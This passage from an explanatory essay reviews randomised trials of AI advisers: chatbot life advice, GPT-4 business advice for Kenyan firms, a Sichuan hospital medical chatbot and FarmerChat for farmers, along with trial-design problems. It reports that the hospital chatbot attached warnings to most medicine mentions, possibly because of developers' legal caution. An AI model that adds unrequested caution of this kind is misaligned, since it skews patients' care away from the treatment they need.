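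The result also applies only to one conversation and a few weeks. Advice to sleep more could work in that time, but advice to retrain or leave a partner could not, and might make someone feel worse before they felt better. Participants had signed up for a paid study and mostly brought fairly minor problems, so many had little to gain. Nobody checked whether they had done what they said, and "followed" could mean anything from going for one walk to ending a relationship.

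Within the advice groups, the trial also randomized whether the chatbot received a participant's details and questionnaire answers, so this comparison is as sound as the main one. When it did, 77.7 percent of participants said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not. Participants whose chatbot had this information also scored 0.05 higher on well-being at the second survey (0.01 to 0.08), which only brought them level with the control group. Of those who called their problem very severe, 62 percent still reported following the advice. If chatbots do give bad advice on serious matters, many users will probably act on it.

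### Kenyan firms: no average effect and two opposite ones

A firm's profit is closer to a final outcome than a mood score is, and nobody disputes that more profit is better. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs that ran from May to November 2023. Their businesses included farms, food stalls and internet cafés, and the typical owner was 26 and had been trading for a year. Half of them, chosen at random, received an assistant on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one.

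The other half received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization as a placebo. As in Odisha, people might report better results out of politeness, and the guides gave both groups some reason to do so. There is no sign that the control group used the guides, so they are a good stand-in for no help at all but a weaker check on politeness, since an unread guide creates less obligation than weeks of conversation. More than a third of the owners already used ChatGPT every week, so the trial measures what this assistant added to the tools they had.

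The outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, which owners reported in four surveys over about two months. The table gives the effects of the offer in standard deviations. "Weaker" and "stronger" firms are those below and above the median before the trial.

| Firms | Effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
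| Stronger | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Gap between stronger and weaker | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The average effect could easily be zero. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version a journal later published, estimates that weaker firms lost nearly 10 percent and that stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%".

### How far to trust the split

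Splitting firms by past performance is valid because the researchers knew each firm's record before the lottery, and the lottery assigned the assistant at random within each half. Weaker firms with the assistant can therefore be compared fairly with weaker firms without it. Splitting people by whether they followed advice does not allow such a comparison.

Researchers can split a sample in many ways and report whichever split happens to look interesting. If the assistant had the same effect on everyone, a test of one split would still look significant 5 percent of the time. With three independent splits, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³ = 14 percent, and with twenty it is 64 percent. Otis and colleagues had registered three splits in advance, by past performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only the first showed a clear difference, with a p-value of 0.01. The online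 appendix to their published version corrects for the number of tests. The correction multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, which gives 0.03, so the difference remains significant, though not by a wide margin.

Even if the two halves really differ, the stronger firms may not have gained. The interval for the effect on them includes zero, so the assistant might have hurt weaker firms and done nothing for the rest. The evidence that weaker firms lost is firmer than the evidence that stronger firms gained, which is a concern for anyone hoping to offer such a tool to poor entrepreneurs.

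The finding also conflicts with most earlier experiments, in which AI helped the weakest performers most. Those experiments gave people a defined task, such as writing a press release, and a weak writer can copy a good draft. Running a shop is different enough that the pattern could well reverse. But a surprising result from 640 firms, all reporting their own profits, should be tested in a second trial before anyone relies on it. That trial should also use a newer model, because GPT-4 was far less capable than the models available in 2026.

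### One result and two explanations

In the February 2024 version, Otis and colleagues argued that weaker firms did worse because they asked about harder problems. They used a language model to score how closely each question resembled one from a business in serious trouble. A question from the owner of a shoe shop near bankruptcy scored high, while one from someone planning to expand a thriving cereal shop scored low. Weaker firms' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on average, but with a p-value of 0.10, this is thin evidence. The argument also has a gap, because a drought or a price war would hurt similar firms in the control group just as much. If weaker firms that got the advice did worse than similar firms without it, the advice itself must have made things worse, for example by costing them money.

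In a later working paper, Otis and colleagues dropped this explanation. They said that weaker and stronger firms had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but had chosen different suggestions and carried them out differently. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker firms were more likely to take up generic ideas such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger ones chose ideas that suited their circumstances.

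Two conversations in the appendix illustrate this. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The assistant suggested measures including bulk discounts and small free gifts, and later recommended selling yoghurt and cheese. The seller tried yoghurt, and it failed. The owner of a fast-food stall from the stronger half objected that a more unusual menu would cost more to prepare and might drive away customers on low incomes. The researchers selected both examples, so the conversations don't show how often the explanation holds.

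Owners' descriptions of the changes they had made provide a broader test. Among weaker firms, about 41 percent of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised this by 12 percentage points. Among stronger firms, it made no clear difference. This fits the new explanation. But in the same table in Otis and colleagues' appendix, stronger firms in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising 55 percent of the time, slightly more than weaker firms with the assistant, so they can't be harmful in general. Perhaps they harm only firms with thin margins, or weaker firms carry them out badly, but the trial did not test either idea.

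The change of explanation does not discredit the trial, because the lottery supports the estimate of the assistant's effect, and that estimate barely moved between versions. The lottery gives much less support to any explanation of the effect, because chance did not decide what owners asked or which suggestions they took. The researchers had registered seven possible mechanisms, including better management and better use of time, and found no consistent effect on any of them. They arrived at both published explanations afterwards, by searching the conversations and survey answers.

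The two explanations also lead to different remedies. If hard questions were the problem, the assistant should recognise a failing business and suggest a different kind of help. If poor choices were the problem, it should offer fewer generic ideas, or a human coach should help owners to choose. Holtz said the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something that would help most people. Someone would have to test that claim in another trial, randomly selecting which owners get the tweaked version.

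### A chatbot that prefers tests to medicines

The Chinese trial, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), took place at a large public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025. Patients there book directly with specialists and see them for about nine minutes. The researchers worked with a company that had built a medical chatbot on a general-purpose language model. When a patient booked online, usually a day ahead, a lottery determined whether they received a link to the chatbot.

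When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any warning 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.8 percent for antibiotics and 3.8 percent for traditional Chinese medicine. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11 percent of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 59 percent of its replies.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of lawsuits, since a patient harmed by a recommended drug might sue, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines include protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. The pattern also has a medical reason, because a chatbot that cannot examine anyone should hesitate to endorse an antibiotic, and a test would provide more information. When the researchers sent the patients' opening messages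 to six other models, all of them recommended tests far more freely than medicines, but the share of medicine mentions without a warning ranged from 10 to 56 percent. The models should have agreed more closely if only the medical evidence mattered, so developers' choices probably determine at least how strong the caution is.

The advice reached the consulting room. The next table gives the effects of the offer, in percentage points, for 11,666 visits.

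| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Any medicine prescribed | 87% | −4.6 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | 18% | −2.2 |
| Antibiotics prescribed | 13% | −1.5 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 |

Chance could fairly easily explain the last of these effects, but not the others.

### From 4.6 points to 27

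Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had a link, a take-up of 17.1 percent. Users were more often young, male and employed. Dividing the effect of the offer by take-up gives the effect of use:

4.6 ÷ 0.17 = 27 percentage points

The chatbot apparently cut the share of people who left with a prescription by 27 percentage points, with an interval of about 19 to 34, among those who used it because they had the link. The same division gives an increase of 16 points in testing.

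The calculation assumes that the offer did nothing for the other 83 percent. This is open to doubt, because the hospital also sent a separate message urging patients to use the tool before their visit. Some may have ignored the chatbot but arrived with more questions, or with less faith in the doctor. The effect of the offer is really a weighted sum:

4.6 = 0.17 × effect on users + 0.83 × effect on non-users

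The table shows how quickly the answer changes if the second term is not zero.

| Fall in prescribing among non-users | Implied fall among users |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 27 points |
| 1 point | 22 points |
| 2 points | 17 points |
| 3 points | 12 points |
| 5.5 points | 0 points |

A message that merely recommends a tool probably has little effect on prescribing, so most of the change presumably came from the conversations. But 27 points may be too high, judging by the conversation logs. Most exchanges were very short, with 1,192 patient messages across 956 visits. The chatbot mentioned traditional medicine in 11 percent of its replies, or about 130, so it raised the subject before at most 14 percent of these visits. Yet using the chatbot is estimated to have reduced prescriptions of traditional medicine by 13 percentage points. If that estimate is right, almost every conversation that mentioned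 traditional medicine must have prevented a prescription, even though only 18 percent of visits produced one.

General warnings about medicines may have put patients off traditional ones too. The 13-point estimate is also imprecise, with an interval of about 5 to 21. The offer may still have affected some people who never used the chatbot. A third group that received only a message about preparing for the visit would have tested this. The 4.6-point estimate does not depend on the assumption that the offer had no effect on these people.

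### A lottery for doctors and a lottery for patients

The researchers randomly divided 179 doctors into a group of 117, whose patients might get the chatbot, and a group of 62, whose patients would not. They then randomly chose which patients in the first group would get it. The doctors did not know about the experiment.

Chen and colleagues could have missed a spillover like the one from the deworming pills in Kenya if they had used only the second lottery. A doctor who meets several patients wary of antibiotics may start prescribing fewer to everyone, including patients in the control group. The first lottery allowed them to check for this by comparing the control patients with patients of doctors who never met anyone with a link. They found no difference, so doctors do not seem to have changed their general habits.

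This may not hold once AI use is common. Half of the first group's patients had the link, and 17 percent of those patients used it, so these doctors saw a user in about one visit in twelve. Doctors might well adapt if half their patients arrived with a chatbot's opinion.

The effect also varied between doctors. Prescribing fell by about 10 points among doctors who said that patients' outside knowledge was very helpful, and by 3.5 points among the rest. But the doctors answered this question after the experiment, so a good or bad month with well-prepared patients may have influenced their answers. Splitting doctors by their prescribing records from before the trial is safer, like splitting the Kenyan firms by past profits. The offer cut prescriptions of traditional medicine by 2.8 points among doctors who had previously prescribed a lot of it and by only 0.5 points among the others.

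Once the links stopped, the two groups of doctors treated their patients alike again. In the same patients' visits between October and December, the effect on prescribing had gone, but those who had once had the link were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test. Patients may have remembered the advice or gone on to use other chatbots. But the estimate is only marginally significant and is for one of several outcomes the researchers checked, so it could also be due to chance.

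### Fewer prescriptions, but better or worse?

A fall in prescribing is harder to judge than a rise in profit would have been in Kenya, and Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients gained. Chinese hospitals have long prescribed too many antibiotics, which breeds resistant bacteria, so a fall in those prescriptions is probably welcome. But traditional medicines and antibiotics together can account for at most 3.7 (2.2 + 1.5) of the 4.6 points. Some patients therefore seem to have gone without other drugs, and nobody checked whether they needed them. The additional tests may have found illnesses early or merely cost money. Spending on medicines fell slightly and estimated spending on tests rose by a similar amount, so the total stayed about the same.

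The trial also did not measure health. Fewer patients came back within two weeks, but this could be because more of them had recovered, had lost confidence in the hospital, or were asking a chatbot instead.

Patients' own opinions are inconclusive. Of the chatbot users who answered a survey, 84 percent called it very helpful. But only 84.5 percent of respondents with the link said they would fully follow the doctor's advice, compared with about 90 percent of the control group. This comparison is unreliable because only 13 percent of patients answered, and those with the link answered less often. Hospital records, which cover all the patients, show that both groups bought their medicines and completed their tests at similar rates. Even if the link did make patients less likely to follow a prescription, whether that was good for them would depend on whether they needed the drug.

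Better data could narrow the disagreement. Independent doctors could review a random sample of visits, without knowing who had the link, and judge whether patients got medicines and tests they didn't need or missed ones they did. The hospital could also count how many tests found something that required treatment. If the extra tests found illness about as often as the usual ones, that would suggest patients had been missing useful tests, but if they almost never found any, the chatbot was mostly sending people for tests they didn't need.

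## FarmerChat: evaluating an adviser that changes during the trial

The British, Kenyan and Chinese trials each followed people for a few weeks or months. Farming advice takes longer to test, because a farmer who plants differently has to wait for the harvest, and one season may be unusually wet or dry. Two randomised trials of FarmerChat, an AI adviser for small farmers, will each last more than a year and a half. Neither has reported results yet. Meanwhile, Digital Green, the non-profit that makes FarmerChat, has cited a user survey as evidence that it works, and has kept changing the adviser.

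Farmers use FarmerChat to ask about crops, livestock, pests or the weather by text, voice or photograph. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* (2026) reports that FarmerChat serves about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. Digital Green's chief executive, Rikin Gandhi, wrote the paper with the economist Tim Ohlenburg.

### Seven users in ten

In *Cultivating the Future* (2026), Digital Green cites an "impact study" as evidence that its approach works, reporting that 70 percent of farmers had applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days. The study, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), was a telephone survey of 450 Kenyan users with no comparison group.

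It was a careful survey of its kind. The interviewers could see what each farmer had recently asked FarmerChat, but not the reply. They asked what the farmer had done as a result, and analysts later compared this with the advice. The share of farmers shrinks as the test gets stricter:

- 70 percent said they had applied some advice in the past 30 days.
- About two thirds named an action or decision that followed from a recent question.
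- About half named one that at least partly matched FarmerChat's reply.
- About a quarter named one that matched it fully.

Even the last figure does not measure a treatment effect. The most common action was choosing a crop to plant, which every farmer has to do anyway, and some would have chosen the same crop without asking. In the survey, 78 percent also said they had a "much better" season because of the advice. This result has the same weakness as the early before-and-after claims for the Millennium Villages, since good rain would have helped farmers without the app too. The British trial also showed that people can follow a chatbot's advice and end up no better off than a control group.

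The users were also unusually well educated for farmers. Just over half had been to a university or polytechnic, so we can learn little from the survey about how people with less schooling would get on. Digital Green's summary differs somewhat from the survey. In the summary, 73 percent were using such a service for the first time, compared with 83 percent in the Kenyan survey. The summary mentions farmers in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, so it may draw on another survey as well.

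Ohlenburg and Gandhi accept that such self-reports are "no substitute for an RCT" (a randomised controlled trial). They treat the 70 percent as a reason to pay for one, which is sensible, because a large trial would have been a waste of money if hardly anyone had acted on the advice.

### Two trials in 917 villages

The table is based on the two public registrations, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) for Kenya and the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026).

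| | Kenya | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 600 in Nakuru County | 317 in the Oromia region |
| Planned sample | 3,000 | 2,600 farmers and 317 farm advisers |
| Groups | 150 villages each: control, FarmerChat, a motivational video, both | 105 control, 106 with trained advisers, 106 with trained advisers who also sign up farmers |
| Main outcomes | Use of farming advice, knowledge and practices, decision-making | Use of FarmerChat, knowledge, confidence, practices, productivity |
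| Secondary outcomes include | Productivity, income, consumption, food security | Food security, food consumption, aspirations |
| Dates | September 2025 to March 2027 | May 2026 to January 2028 |

In both countries, whole villages are assigned at random, which limits spillovers. These could otherwise be large, because 79 percent of the users 60 Decibels interviewed had passed on FarmerChat's advice in the previous month.

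The Kenyan design gets two experiments out of one sample. Researchers can compare the 300 villages that have FarmerChat with the 300 that don't, because half of each set also gets the video. With five farmers per village and an assumed intracluster correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2. The smallest effect that the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting is then:

2.8 × √(2 × 1.2 ÷ 1,500) = 0.11 standard deviations

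The phone service in Odisha improved farmers' knowledge by 0.11 standard deviations and their use of core practices by 0.07. If FarmerChat has similar effects, the Kenyan trial has a good chance of detecting the improvement in knowledge but could easily miss the improvement in practices.

Effects on income are even harder to detect. The Ethiopian researchers calculate that the smallest rise in farm revenue they can reliably detect is about 21 percent. The Odisha service raised harvests by about 4 percent. To detect a 4 percent rise in revenue, the Ethiopian trial would need (21 ÷ 4)² ≈ 28 times as many farmers, or more than 70,000. FarmerChat could therefore be well worth its cost even if the trial finds no clear effect on revenue.

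The registration may also overstate the trial's ability to detect changes in farming practices. It equates 0.17 standard deviations with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in fertiliser use, from 45 percent. But when 45 percent of answers to a yes-or-no question are yes, the standard deviation is √(0.45 × 0.55), or about 50 points, so 0.17 of it is 8.5 points. Unless the researchers defined the standard deviation differently, the trial can detect only much larger changes than the registration suggests.

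The evaluators are not completely independent of Digital Green. The International Food Policy Research Institute, which is involved in both trials, also works with Digital Green on user testing of the app, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. But both teams have publicly registered their main outcomes.

### An app that keeps changing

Digital Green's research shows how different two versions of an adviser can be. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) used questions from farmers in the Indian state of Bihar. Agricultural experts corrected the answers, and the team broke the corrected answers into single facts, such as how much urea to apply and on which day. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on such facts. The share of the experts' facts that appeared in its answers rose from 26.2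 to 50.3 percent.

Suppose Digital Green makes an improvement of that size between two seasons of a trial, and the old version raises harvests by 1 percent and the new one by 5 percent. The trial's average of 3 percent is wrong for both versions. Reporting the seasons separately helps only a little, because the second season also had different weather and the farmers had a year's practice with the app by then. The control group shows how the weather affected harvests without FarmerChat, but not whether the advice was more useful in a wet year than in a dry one.

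An update can also change the kind of treatment farmers receive. In February 2026 Digital Green was preparing to add an AI agent that would compare local fertiliser prices and help farmers buy. If the agent raised incomes, it might do so through cheaper fertiliser rather than better advice.

Many evaluators will face this problem. In *AI RCTs Are Booming* (Center for Global Development, 2026), Ohlenburg et al. searched two registries of trials in economics and development. They found that AI-related trials are on course to make up one in five of those registered in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. They counted any trial whose description mentions terms such as machine learning or facial recognition, so the share that tests AI advice is much smaller.

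The average AI-related trial is planned to last 11.3 months. At the rate the leading laboratories release flagship models, that spans more than three generations, and the Kenyan FarmerChat trial will span at least five. But a new model affects FarmerChat only if Digital Green adopts it, and in early 2026 the organisation was still promoting its use of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. The general chatbots that farmers could use instead may therefore improve faster than the app in the trial.

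### When the control group finds its own chatbot

Suppose 60 percent of farmers in the FarmerChat villages use the app, and each user earns $20 a year more than they would with no AI advice. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no farmer in these villages uses another chatbot. The average gain there is then 0.6 × $20 = $12 a year per farmer. The table shows what the trial would measure as general chatbots improve and spread through the control villages.

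| Control farmers using a general chatbot | Gain for each of them | Average gain in control villages | Average gain in FarmerChat villages | Measured effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $0 | $12 | +$12 |
| 40% | $15 | $6 | $12 | +$6 |
| 60% | $25 | $15 | $12 | −$3 |

FarmerChat is equally useful in every row, but its measured effect falls from $12 to −$3 because the trial goes from comparing AI advice with no AI advice to comparing one AI adviser with another. The negative result in the last row is correct, since those farmers would have done better if nobody had steered them towards FarmerChat.

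The effect of use also changes meaning. In the second row, dividing by the app's take-up gives 6 ÷ 0.6 = $10. If all the farmers who would turn to a general chatbot are among those who would use FarmerChat, this is an average over two kinds of user. Two thirds gain $5, because they would otherwise have had a chatbot worth $15, and the other third gain the full $20. An evaluator who instead divides by the difference in the use of any AI gets 6 ÷ (0.6 − 0.4) = $30, which is more than the largest gain any farmer had, $20.

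A ministry deciding whether to pay for FarmerChat needs to compare it with whatever farmers would otherwise use, but that comparison would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether AI advice helps farmers at all. Both need to know how many control farmers used each tool, so researchers should ask control farmers about their tool use in every survey.

The problem may be smaller for farmers than for city businesses. Many of the Kenyan entrepreneurs already used ChatGPT, whereas 87 percent of the FarmerChat users surveyed in 2025 said they could not easily find a good alternative. But they will have plenty of time to find one before the trial ends in 2027 or 2028.

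### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can run shorter trials. The Center for Global Development points to an AI tutor that Fab AI and Google DeepMind tested on more than 1,700 pupils in Sierra Leone. The pupils' maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks. But a trial that short cannot show whether pupils remember the maths a year later, and eight weeks is too short to grow a maize crop. J-PAL's *Test, learn, adapt* (2026) attributes the length and cost of many trials to the questions researchers design them to answer, often about long-term outcomes, rather than to randomisation. Shortening the trial usually means leaving those questions unanswered.

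Another proposal is to add a group that gets a cheaper model, or one that works on most phones. An older model would serve a similar purpose. If farmers do equally well with the old model and the new one, the next model will probably not change the result much either, and the trial's findings will stay useful for longer. But dividing 3,000 farmers into three groups instead of two makes each comparison about 22 percent less precise. The difference between two models is also likely to be small. If one raises harvests by 4 percent and the other by 3 percent, detecting the one-point gap between them takes 16 times as many farmers per group as detecting the four-point effect.

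Digital Green could also randomise continuously, giving each new version to some users while others keep the old one. Technology companies call this A/B testing. Both groups farm in the same season, so differences in weather between seasons no longer distort the comparison. However, because everyone has some version of the app, these tests can show that each version is better than the last but not that any version is better than having no app. A permanent group without the app would solve this, but those farmers would have to go without something that may help them, and some would find another chatbot. Freezing the app for the whole trial would give a clear result for one version, but that version may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

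The Center for Global Development wants a registry where researchers post results at the middle and end of a trial, before they write a paper. It would also record failed pilots, the models used and what they cost. Governments would learn the results sooner, and disappointing results would be harder to hide. But early results are less thoroughly checked, and midpoint results can change by the end of the trial. The registry would need to include the underlying data as well as the headline numbers, so that outsiders could catch errors like the one about child deaths in the Millennium Villages.

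None of these remedies makes a result permanent. The Center calls it an open question how to design trials whose findings carry over from one model to the next. This is a problem of external validity, as it was with the Kenyan contract teachers, but here the treatment changes even if the place and the people stay the same.

### Four stages of evidence

The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), published by the Center for Global Development with The Agency Fund and IDinsight, divides evaluation into four levels. Its contributors include Gabriel Demombynes, who had checked the claims made for the Millennium Villages, and Robert Korom of Penda Health. The table applies these levels to FarmerChat, mostly with figures from Ohlenburg and Gandhi.

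| Level | Question | Evidence on FarmerChat | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Share of expert facts recalled rose from 26 to 50 percent in one test | Whether farmers will use it |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Simpler registration raised completed sign-ups by 21 percent; queries rose 31 percent when one phone company waived data charges | Whether they do anything differently |
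| 3. User | Do thoughts, feelings and behaviour change? | Seven in ten Kenyan users said they had acted on advice | Whether they would have done so anyway, and whether it paid |
| 4. Impact | Do outcomes such as yields and incomes improve? | Two trials under way | Whether the next version does as well |

The first three levels are cheap and quick, and they help a developer find faults. For example, interviews showed Digital Green that many women held back because they did not trust the app, which more advertising would not have fixed. According to *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*, the Center added case studies of five organisations in December 2026 because users of the playbook wanted to see how others had applied it.

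Many developers do not reach the fourth level. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organisations that build AI tools for health, justice and other public services. Most measured impact through early signs. Adalat AI, which makes tools for courts, treats higher productivity as a proxy for better justice. The organisations explained that final outcomes take years, their systems keep changing, and small teams cannot afford long trials.

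J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), written for governments and donors, insists more strongly on randomised trials. It says that data on engagement and technical performance cannot show whether people learn more, earn more or become healthier, though it acknowledges that few trials of AI have been completed so far. It also recommends comparing AI with alternatives that do not use it. Neither FarmerChat trial has a group that gets recorded phone messages like those in Odisha, so neither can show whether a conversation with an AI helps farmers more than a recording does.

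### Stopping too early

An evaluator who stops at the first level may approve an accurate adviser that nobody uses. Stopping at the second is riskier, because people can like a poor adviser. In the Kenyan survey, 94 percent of users said FarmerChat had answered their questions completely. In the test on Bihar's crops, even the improved model left out half the facts that experts thought belonged in the answer. The two figures come from different countries and possibly different versions, but farmers who ask because they don't know the answer have difficulty noticing what is missing.

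More use can be a bad sign. For example, a farmer may send five questions because the first four answers were unclear. Ohlenburg and Gandhi similarly note that users who looked at FarmerChat's picture stories had longer sessions, which could reflect interest or confusion.

The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* suggests combining measures from the second and third levels into a surrogate index, like the one for Riverside's job programme. Such an index can become unreliable when the app changes. Suppose that farmers who asked more questions under the old version went on to earn more. If the new version gives shorter answers that force people to ask again, the index will wrongly predict higher earnings. A developer would have to check the index against real harvests after each major update, which brings back much of the waiting the index was meant to avoid.

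An evaluation that stops at the third level can miss harm, because acting on advice may leave people worse off. An evaluator who counted only changes in behaviour would have recorded a success among the weaker Kenyan firms, even though the AI assistant seems to have lowered their profits.

The Kenyan FarmerChat trial could leave a similar gap. Its main outcomes are mostly about knowledge, practices and decision-making, and income is a secondary outcome. If farmers with the app use more fertiliser, the trial would show that FarmerChat changes how they farm, but it may be too small to detect whether they earn more.
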